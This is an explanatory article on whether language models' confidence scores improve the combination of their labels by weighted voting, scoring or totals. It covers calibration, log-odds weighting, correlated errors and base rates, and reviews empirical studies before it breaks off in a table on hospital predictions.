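# Does a Language Model's Confidence in a Single Label Help When Predictions Are Combined?

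## What does it mean to weight a label by the model's confidence?

Confidence weighting combines several uncertain judgements into one result, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers and companies now use them to label data in bulk, for example to mark posts as hostile, sort products by material, or check whether an answer meets a criterion. Single labels are often wrong, so people combine many of them by voting, adding them into a score, or counting them over a dataset. Usually every label counts the same, but a model can also estimate how likely each label is to be right, and that estimate can be used to weight the label. Whether this improves the combined result has to be tested.

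A researcher gives a model a post from a support forum. The writer lost a job in March, has slept badly since a separation, and ends by telling the other members that they have been no use at all. The researcher asks four yes-or-no questions about the post: does it mention trouble at work, does it mention the end of a relationship, does it mention drug or alcohol abuse, and is its tone hostile? Each of these four properties is an attribute. A label is the value the model gives to one attribute of one item on one occasion, so asking about the tone twice yields two labels. Each label has a confidence, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. The model might answer "yes" for work with confidence 0.95, "yes" for the relationship with 0.90, "no" for drugs and alcohol with 0.85, and "yes" for hostility with 0.60. The low confidence for hostility seems fair, since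 the last line could express despair as easily as an attack.

Real projects use a similar set-up. In *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Liakata, Hills and colleagues had models label Reddit posts for eight categories of life event and seven groups of symptoms, with a separate confidence for every category. The labelling prompt for *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of exchanges between people and a language model on social media, has one field for whether a thread is a discussion and another for a confidence from 0 to 5. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) describes much the same method for labelling the sentiment of posts in online health communities, with a confidence from 0 to 1.

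### Four sources of confidence

The obvious way to get a model's confidence in its label is to ask the model. Its answer, usually a number, is its stated confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also includes confidence inferred from hedging phrases, so "probably hostile" would count.

Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before it writes. If "yes" has probability 0.6 at the point where the model answers the question about hostility, the confidence in that label is 0.6. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers only the permitted answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. When the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning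 has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes "yes", so the probability of that word is close to 1 even if the earlier reasoning was uncertain. Liakata and colleagues encountered this problem and instead averaged the model's uncertainty over the written reasoning for each category.

P(True) also uses token probabilities, but takes them from a follow-up question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and measured the probability of "true". For the forum post, the model would first label the tone hostile and would then be asked whether "hostile" is correct.

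To measure agreement-based confidence, a researcher gives the model the same query several times, with some randomness in the output, and calculates the share of replies that return the same label. If three out of five replies are "yes", the confidence in "yes" is 0.6. The model is not asked how confident it is. Some researchers reword the query each time, but *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) points out that small changes of wording often change the meaning, so the replies may differ because the questions did.

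| Source | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output only | About 1.7 times the tokens of the bare label |
| Token-probability confidence | Probabilities of the output tokens | No extra tokens |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the output tokens | One short follow-up per label |
| Agreement-based confidence | Text output only | One full query per repetition |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, who counted input and output tokens for short classification tasks. Four repeated queries used 4.0 times as many tokens as the baseline. The multiple for a stated number falls to about 1.3 when the model reasons at length first, because the few extra tokens are then a smaller share of the total. P(True) also adds relatively little to a long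 answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, estimate that the follow-up adds about 20 tokens to read and one to write, compared with several hundred for the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the same ordering, with one pass for stated or token-probability confidence and one pass per sample for agreement.

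The choice of confidence measure now depends more on access than on cost. The documentation of AI SDK, a third-party programming library, lists token probabilities among the settings that OpenAI's GPT-6 and later models do not support. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that the layer through which OpenAI's software can reach Claude ignores requests for token probabilities. The layer also returns only one answer per request, so ten repetitions require ten requests. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer complains that these models no longer return the probabilities that were available from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers using most leading commercial models are therefore left with stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. Token probabilities and P(True) remain practical mainly for open-weight models, which anyone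 can download and run.

### Votes, scores and totals

Suppose the researcher has *n* labels of one attribute, *y*₁ to *yₙ*. The unweighted vote picks the value that occurs most often:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$$

Here the bracket equals 1 when label *i* has the value *a* and 0 otherwise. The weighted vote gives each label a weight:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$$

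In the simplest version, each label's weight is its confidence, *wᵢ* = *cᵢ*. Suppose three of five labels for the post's tone are "hostile", with confidences 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60, and the other two are "not hostile", each with confidence 0.95. The unweighted vote is three to two for "hostile", but the weighted vote is 1.90 to 1.75 for "not hostile".

Researchers also use other weights. Zhang and colleagues turned the phrases "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain" into weights of 3, 2 and 1, and in another run used a score from 0 to 10 as the weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues pass the confidences through an exponential function with an adjustable temperature. A very high temperature makes all weights equal, which gives the unweighted vote, while at a very low temperature the label with the highest confidence determines the result.

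What a weight does depends on what the labels have in common, and there are four arrangements to keep apart.

*One model labels the same attribute several times.* The five labels above are an example. Giving some labels more weight than others can greatly reduce the number needed. Taubenfeld and colleagues give a hypothetical case with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time. An unweighted vote needs 40 labels to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than 10 are enough if right labels weigh twice as much as wrong ones. Agreement-based confidence cannot help here if it comes from the same set of labels. Each "hostile" would get a weight of 3/5 and each "not hostile" a weight of 2/5, so the majority would still win, only by a larger margin.

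When several models label the same attribute, the weight also favours one model over another. If two models disagree, an unweighted vote is a tie, and weighting by confidence picks the label from the more confident model. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) studied such pairs in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, on tasks including stance detection and hate speech. The two models may use the confidence scale differently. If one attaches 0.95 to nearly everything and the other rarely goes above 0.80, the first model's label will be chosen in almost every disagreement, whether or not it is correct. Elahi and colleagues therefore adjust each model's confidence using a small set of items with known answers before combining the labels.

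*Different attributes of one item go into a score or a decision.* A researcher might count how many signs of distress the post contains. Three of the four labels are "yes", so the unweighted score is 0.75. If each label counts in proportion to its confidence, the score is 2.45/3.30, or 0.74. Because the labels answer different questions, weighting makes an attribute with a doubtful label count less toward the score, rather than replacing that label with a better one. This may be wrong if the purpose is to decide whether a moderator should remove the post, because hostility matters most to that decision and has the lowest confidence. Liakata and colleagues used their attribute labels in a similar step, in which another model predicted the writer's well-being on a scale from 1 to 10. Several versions of that step used only the names of the labels, without any confidence.

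*Labels are totalled over a dataset.* *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) is an example of the labelling involved, with a model assigning a language, a sentiment and a set of topics to each of many posts. In such work, only the share of posts with a given label matters. Weighting by confidence changes how much each post counts towards that share, which can make the share wrong even when every label is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forum posts are hostile, and the model labels every post correctly, with confidence 0.6 for the hostile ones and 0.9 for the rest. The unweighted share of hostile posts is 20%, which is correct, but the weighted share is 120/840, or 14.3%.

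### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a model's confidence is. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the labels with confidence 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right labels get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute level.

Suppose a model labels the tone of 100 forum posts and gets 70 right. If it gives every label a confidence of 0.70, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A second model also gets 70 right, but gives every right label a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. This model has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration, because its average confidence is 0.978 while its accuracy is 0.70, and none of the labels it gave 0.95 are right.

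The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The first model scores 0.5, which means its confidence does not help separate right labels from wrong ones, and the second scores 1. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of labels in the bin. With ten equal bins, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.278. Results for real models are less clear-cut. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had an average AUROC of 0.661 and an average calibration error of 0.235 across four classification datasets.

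The calibrated model's confidence doesn't help in a vote, because equal weights give the same result as no weights. The second model's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones, but using it directly as the weight wastes most of that information. For example, three wrong labels at 0.95 add up to 2.85 and beat two right ones at 0.99, which add up to 1.98. The log-odds weight log(*p*/(1−*p*)) would narrowly reverse that result, because it widens the gaps between confidences near 1. A researcher can use discrimination to decide which labels deserve more weight, while calibration affects how much more they should get.

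A high AUROC can be misleading because it compares labels across questions, while a vote combines only labels for the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and that assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC is also 0.95. But weighting the vote by confidence changes nothing, because all answers to any one question have the same confidence. To improve the vote, confidence would have to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

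The same reasoning applies when attributes of one post are combined into a score. A single confidence for the whole reply gives every attribute the same weight, and separate confidences help little if they are nearly equal. In the experiments by Liakata and colleagues, stated confidence on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.26 to 1.43 points across the categories of a post, compared with 2.15 to 2.61 for agreement-based confidence.

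### The comparison that matters

Confidence helps if combining a fixed set of labels using weights that depend on confidence gives a result closer to the truth than combining the same labels with equal weights. For a vote, closer means that the winning label is right more often. For a score or a total, it means a smaller error.

Weighted and unweighted votes have to be compared on the same labels. Taubenfeld and colleagues ask for confidence only after the answer is complete, so both votes use identical answers. Zhang and colleagues, in a small voting study with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, compared weighted votes with an unweighted vote over answers from a prompt that did not mention confidence, so any difference could come from the weights or the prompt. In a separate test on their open models, removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the prompt matters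 little, but that test did not include gpt-4.1-nano.

Confidence can also be used to decide when to abstain or pass an item to a person. Lin and colleagues treat this as a separate family of methods. When Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues could set aside the 205 with the lowest stated confidence and have 97.9% of the remaining labels right, but somebody would still have to read those 205. With weighting, every post gets a label and every attribute enters the score, so any gain has to come from combining the same labels better. Success at abstaining is not evidence of that gain. The imaginary model with its easy and hard questions would be excellent at picking out what to send to a person, even though its confidence would never change a vote.

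## When should weighting help in theory?

In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best way to combine votes on a yes-or-no question when some voters are more reliable than others. Each vote should count in proportion to its log-odds weight, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the voter's accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) lists three assumptions behind this result. The voters' accuracies are known, both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, and errors are independent given the truth, meaning that for a given true answer, one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence truly restrictive, because a researcher can easily estimate from data how common each answer is.

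### Deriving the log-odds rule

Suppose several models label the tone of the forum post. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the post is hostile, given the labels, are the odds beforehand times a ratio: how probable these labels are if the post is hostile, divided by how probable they are if it is not. The odds beforehand are 1, so they drop out. A model with accuracy *p* answers "yes" with probability *p* if the post is hostile and 1−*p* if it is not. Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by *p*/(1−*p*), and its "no" divides them by the same number. Because the errors are independent, the factors simply multiply:

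$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{labels})}=\prod_{i:\,y_i=\text{yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i:\,y_i=\text{no}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

"Yes" is the more probable answer when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so we can add up the log-odds weights on each side and pick the answer with the larger total. This rule picks the more probable answer for every possible set of labels, so no other rule can be right more often.

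A voter with an accuracy of 0.5 gets no weight, and a voter below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 1. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, give an example with five experts whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best expert's weight is 2.2, more than the other four combined, so the optimal vote always follows that expert and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for an unweighted vote. The weights need not be exact. Abramowitz and Mattei also try much flatter weights, which let the other four overrule the best expert if they all agree, and accuracy falls only to 89.8%.

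Some models are better at recognising one answer than the other. For such models, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives "yes" and "no" different weights. Suppose a model flags 95% of hostile posts but also 30% of harmless ones. Its "yes" multiplies the odds that a post is hostile by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, while its "no" divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

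### Using the confidence in each label

The derivation only requires the chance that a particular label is right, not the model's average accuracy over many posts. If the model's confidence *c* in that label is calibrated, it can replace *p*, and the weight becomes log(*c*/(1−*c*)). The weight then varies from label to label, even when all the labels come from one model. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) uses this weight for groups of people who each report a decision and a confidence.

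Take three labels for the post's tone, one "yes" with confidence 0.9 and two "no" with confidence 0.6 each.

| Weight of a label | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted vote) | 1 | 2 | no |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 1.2 | no |
| Confidence minus 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 0.81 | yes |

The confident label gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes". Dividing by 1.5 for each of the other two labels leaves 4 to 1, so "yes" is right with probability 0.8. The unweighted vote and the summed confidences both give "no", which is wrong four times out of five.

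Summing confidences, the obvious way to weight a vote, differs little from counting every label equally. With two possible answers, a calibrated model that picks the likelier one never has a confidence below 0.5, so no label can weigh more than twice as much as another, and one label cannot outvote two opposing ones. A label at 0.9 weighs 1.5 times as much as a label at 0.6 when the weights are confidences, and 5.4 times as much when they are log-odds.

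Averaging the probability of "yes" works better than summing confidences. In the example, the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.57, so "yes" wins. Averaging is equivalent to weighting each label by its confidence minus 0.5. Berend and Kontorovich analyse this weight for voters whose accuracy is known only from a few test questions, and point out that it approximates the log-odds near 0.5. However, it gives too little influence to one very good voter. If one label with confidence 0.99 opposes six with confidence 0.6, the six win by 0.60 to 0.49, even though the single label has a 0.90 probability of being right.

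Suppose now that the confidences are not all correct, and the "yes" has a confidence of 0.9 but labels like it are right only 70% of the time. Its true odds are 7 to 3, and dividing by 1.5 twice gives odds of 1.04 to 1 for "yes", a probability of 0.51. The weighted vote still picks the more likely answer, but it assigns that answer a probability of 0.8, which is far too high. If labels like the "yes" were right less than 69% of the time, the vote would pick the less likely answer.

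Multiplying every log-odds weight by the same factor doesn't change the winner of the vote, so a model whose log-odds are always twice what they should be still picks the same label. Uneven errors are more dangerous, especially at confidences near 1. A label at 0.999 outweighs seventeen labels at 0.6, and a label at 1 has infinite weight and settles the vote alone. Models do sometimes state a confidence of 100%, so log-odds weighting needs a cap on confidence, perhaps at 0.99.

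### When all voters are equally accurate

Weighting voters by overall accuracy doesn't help if they are all equally accurate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the unweighted vote is then optimal, assuming that errors are independent and that the answer options are shuffled at random, so that no option is favoured and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. The paper's experiments combine answers from different models, but it also applies the result to repeated answers from a single model, where the accuracy is necessarily the same each time. For an attribute with *K* possible values, the paper gives a label with accuracy *p* a weight of log((*K*−1)*p*/(1−*p*)). With four materials to choose from, a label that is right 40% of the time still gets a positive weight of 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

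When equally accurate voters choose between two answers, the chance that the majority is right depends only on their accuracy, *p*, and the margin, *d*, which is the difference between the two vote counts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this chance as 1/(1+((1−*p*)/*p*)^*d*). At an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.845 in both an 8–6 vote and a 2–0 vote.

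Confidence in each label could still help, because it adds information that the rules in these results don't use. Those rules use only the labels and each voter's average accuracy. In *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021) calculate the gain for three independent, perfectly calibrated classifiers that are each right 70% of the time. If their confidence is always 0.70, the combined label is right 78% of the time, the same as for an unweighted vote. With moderate variation in confidence, log-odds weighting raises this to 82%.

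Three such classifiers can reach at most 89% accuracy when combined. They do so when each is certain on 40% of items and guesses on the other 60%, which still averages 70% accuracy. The combined label is then a guess only when all three classifiers are guessing, which happens on 22% of items, and half of those guesses are right. Real models will gain less, because the calculation assumes that the classifiers' uncertainties are independent. Three models that read the same ambiguous post are likely to all be unsure.

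### Shared errors

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues use the example of radiologists who all look at one X-ray to illustrate how judgments can fail to be independent. If the image is poor, it may mislead them all in the same way, and in the worst case their combined opinions are no more informative than one. The same can happen when several models read one post, or when one model reads it several times.

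In the three-label example, the two "no" labels at 0.6 had a combined weight of 0.81. If they always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information, so their combined weight falls to 0.41 and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of "yes" is 0.84. Shared errors strengthen the case for weighting here, because the unweighted vote counts the redundant label in full.

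A log-odds vote can pick the less likely answer when labels share errors, even if their confidences are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two labels are "yes" with confidence 0.8 and one is "no" with confidence 0.9. If their errors are independent, the odds for "yes" are 16 to 9, and the vote correctly picks "yes". If the two "yes" labels share all their errors, the odds are 4 to 9 and "no" is the better answer, but the vote still picks "yes" because the confidences haven't changed. Each confidence measures how reliable one label is, not whether two labels repeat the same evidence.

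A common approximation for the worth of *k* equally correlated labels is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding similar models could never raise this above 1/0.39, or 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product attributes, 21 model configurations come to about 2.6 effective votes. Two configurations of the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for configurations from different families.

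The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, but only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. They are worth 3 if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies. The formula overstates the value of agreement, giving 1.88 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6.

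Weights can correct for some kinds of dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weighted vote is still optimal if the models influence or resemble one another in the same way whatever the true answer is, as long as the weights account for this. If the pattern changes with the true answer, the best rule also depends on which pairs of labels agree, so no fixed set of weights is optimal. In their example with three judges, a calculation that uses each judge's correct accuracy but assumes independence gives one answer a probability of 0.97, when its true probability is 0.04.

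Most of the judges in that example are worse than chance, which makes it an odd model of real labelling. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that even when every judge is better than chance, the error rate of a rule that assumes independence can stay the same however many judges vote. In Kohli's data, standard methods that give better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to dependence, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. Those weights reflected each judge's overall record. Weighting by confidence in each label might do better if models are less confident on the items they all get wrong.

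### Rare attributes

Equal prior odds are a poor assumption for many attributes. Suppose 10% of the forum's posts are hostile, and three calibrated models each give a post a 0.4 probability of being hostile. All three label it "not hostile" with confidence 0.6. The unweighted vote is three to zero for "not hostile", and log-odds weighting gives the same label, with a 0.23 probability that the post is hostile.

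Yet each model's evidence raises the probability of hostility from 0.1 to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by six, from 1/9 to 2/3. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 24 to 1, and the post is hostile with probability 0.96. Log-odds weighting went wrong because each 0.4 already accounts for how rare hostile posts are, so multiplying the three models' odds counts that rarity three times instead of once.

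To correct this, multiply the probabilities and divide by the base rate once for every label after the first:

$$P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{M}P(y\mid x_i)}{P(y)^{M-1}}$$

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive this formula for combining detections from a colour camera and a thermal camera. In practice, the correction improved their results only marginally, and they left it out by default, even on data where some classes were much more common than others.

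For labels from language models, the correction can overshoot. Unlike two cameras, which record different signals, three models that read the same post may all react to the same phrase. If their evidence is entirely shared, the probability of hostility is still 0.4 after three labels, far below the corrected result of 0.96. The right correction also depends on how far the confidences already take the base rate into account. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) shows that, with two experts, the base rate has to be multiplied in once if both ignore it and divided out once if both use it fully. If both give it exactly half its proper weight, simple multiplication is right. A researcher therefore needs to check calibration on posts drawn at random from the forum, since a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless posts would hide any neglect of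 the base rate.

### Numerical scores

When the labels are numbers, such as ratings of the writer's distress from 1 to 10, the usual weight is the inverse of the error variance:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

This weighted average has the smallest possible variance if the ratings measure the same quantity, are not systematically too high or too low, and have independent errors with known variances. Suppose one rating is 8 with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1, and another is 5 with a typical error of 2. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so the weighted average is 7.4, compared with a plain average of 6.5. The error variance is 0.8 for the weighted average, 1 for the first rating alone, and 1.25 for the plain average, so ignoring the second rating would be better than taking a plain average.

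Weighting ratings by a model's confidence requires an assumption about how confidence relates to error variance. For example, using confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 directly as weights gives the first rating 1.5 times the weight of the second, which is optimal only if the second has 1.5 times the error variance of the first. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for scoring the work of AI agents, justifies its confidence weights by assuming a relation of this kind. Chen and colleagues tried the same assumption when averaging the positions of detected objects and found it marginally better than equal weights.

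Correlated errors quickly reduce what the weaker rating can add. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the field to Bates and Granger, who derived the best weights for two correlated forecasts in 1969. For the two distress ratings, the best weight for the weaker one falls to zero when the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, and it is negative at higher correlations.

In practice, the variances and correlations have to be estimated from data, and forecasters have found that errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the weights improve it. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews this work, including Elliott's calculation that the largest possible gain over a simple average is often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it. A project with a few dozen checked ratings may well do better with equal weights.

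### Conditions for a gain

Weights can change a vote only if the labels disagree. Three independent labels that are each right 70% of the time all agree on 37% of items. Labels with shared errors agree more often, so weights can change even fewer votes.

Even when the labels disagree, weighting changes the majority result only if the confidences are far enough apart. If two labels oppose one, the odds that the single label is correct must exceed the product of the odds for the other two.

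| Confidence of each of the two agreeing labels | Confidence the third label needs to win |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

If a model's confidence always lies between 0.90 and 0.95, weighting its votes by confidence can never overturn a two-to-one majority, even with log-odds weights, unless someone first rescales the confidences to match the model's true accuracy.

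The confidences must also favour the right label on the item being labelled. Suppose a model labels one post many times and is right in 40% of its answers. As the number of labels grows, an unweighted vote becomes more certain to be wrong. A weighted vote will eventually get the post right if right labels have, on average, more than 1.5 times the weight of wrong ones, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Weighting can also do harm. If the model is right in 60% of its answers but its wrong labels have, on average, more than 1.5 times the weight of its right ones, the weighted vote will eventually be wrong where the unweighted vote would have been right. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proves a similar result for a different measure of confidence, which is how often the model reaches the same answer again when it restarts partway through its reasoning. With two possible answers,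 weighting by this measure beats the unweighted vote if the model reproduces right answers more often than wrong ones.

Finally, weighting can help on an item only if at least one model labels it correctly. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no weighting of their labels could have produced the right answer on those items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong.

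## Does a model's confidence separate its right labels from its wrong ones?

Right labels tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but the difference is usually small, and on some tasks it disappears. Most of the evidence concerns stated confidence, the confidence a model reports when asked, which is often the only kind a commercial model provides directly. Stated confidence would be as informative as token probabilities if models reported those probabilities when asked.

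### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence that models state in their answers with the token probability of those answers. They tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all small by current standards, on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Across the items of a task, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

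The correlation was much stronger, at 0.48, when the researchers averaged each measure over all the items in a setting (one model, one task and one prompt) and compared the settings. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models, which have not. The correlation between averages was −0.005 among instruction-tuned models alone and 0.26 among base models.

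The item-level correlation is weak partly because stated scores bunch near the top of the scale. The smaller base models often gave 8 or 10 to most items. If a model gives ten answers a 9, readers can't tell from the scores which answer is least certain, even if the token probabilities differ widely. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities also bunch near 1.

Models with more spread in their stated scores had higher average correlations. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 8-billion-parameter base model rose from 1.16 to 1.32 points, and the average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation in the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71, and the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. These models differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison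 that spreading out the scores would help. Across all settings, greater spread also went with a larger gap between the stated number and the token probability, so a model that uses more of the scale doesn't necessarily give its answers the right scores.

Instruction tuning made calibration worse but had no clear effect on ranking. The calibration error of stated confidence was 0.29 in instruction-tuned models and 0.19 in their base versions. The average correlation was slightly higher in the instruction-tuned models (0.17 against 0.12), but that difference could be chance.

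The wording of the prompt also changes a model's stated confidence. In a test on three models, praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised average confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 and cut its correlation with token probabilities from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks also raised confidence, but by less. Asking the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities had no significant effect. The example answers in the prompt mattered more. Two examples with the same score made the model's own scores bunch together, and a very high example pushed them towards 8 to 10. Two close but different scores, such as 5 and 6, preserved more of the spread. If a researcher uses confidence to weight labels from differently worded prompts, the weights may therefore partly reflect the wording.

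Even a perfect correlation would show only that the two measures agree, and both could be high on the same wrong labels. In one of the eight tasks, the models had to choose which altered version of a name is a joke, such as "the polling stones" for the Rolling Stones. They were often wrong, yet the correlation was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence may depend on how familiar the altered name looks. Token probabilities are not a reliable guide to whether a label is right either. Their calibration error in the instruction-tuned models was also about 0.29.

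Stated confidence may still be useful despite the weak correlation, since it could contain information about correctness that token probabilities lack. In the small vote with gpt-4.1-nano, weighting by stated confidence gave better results. Researchers have to compare stated confidence with known answers to find out how well it predicts correctness.

### Survey ratings and personal attributes

In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) report a large test with a clear positive result. They work at Dimension Labs, a company with its own platform for labelling text. They had models read the written comments from 9,961 surveys of baseball fans, predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the game, and mark their confidence as high, medium or low. In the best run, with GPT-4.1, 75% of high-confidence predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, compared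 with 45% of medium-confidence ones. The average error was 1.06 points for high confidence and 1.86 for medium. Since 69% of all predictions were within one point, about four in five must have had high confidence.

This difference is large enough to matter for weighting. If error variance grows with the square of the average error, a high-confidence rating should get about three times the weight of a medium-confidence one. But the predictions were also biased, and weighting can't remove a bias they share. Of those that missed by two points or more, 86% were too low, typically because a fan complained about queues or parking but still enjoyed the day.

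Hong and colleagues think the confidence label reflects how clearly the comment supports a particular rating. A simple keyword search separated the predictions similarly. Predictions were within one point for 86% of comments with only positive keywords and for 44% of those with only negative ones. Much of what the model's confidence adds may therefore be information about which comments are easy to rate.

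Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, also report that accuracy rises with confidence. Their system, AutoProfiler, used GPT-4 to infer personal attributes of Reddit users, with a confidence from 1 to 5 for each attribute. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes and counted each as correct only if both judged it correct.

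| Confidence | Share of attributes | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 85% | 15.0–99.5% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 88% | 26.7–99.3% |
| 3 | 1.53% | 93% | 70.7–98.7% |
| 4 | 15.43% | 100% | 97.6–100% |
| 5 | 82.85% | 100% | 99.5–100% |

The rise in accuracy rests on very few attributes, since the widths of the intervals correspond to only 1, 2 and 16 attributes at the three lowest confidence levels. Accuracies of 85% and 88% are impossible with one and two attributes, so those percentages can't be counts from this sample. The other 98% of attributes had a confidence of 4 or 5, and the researchers judged all of them correct. At best, the score identifies a handful of doubtful labels in a set with almost no errors, so weighting labels by confidence could improve the results very little.

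### Predictions from hospital records

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the stated confidence of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, was nearly constant. The model predicted from tables of hospital data whether a patient had acute kidney injury, using 300 admissions and four prompts. Some prompts included four solved examples, and some the five most important features in XGBoost, a conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of data.

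| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| With XGBoost's top features | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| With solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 |

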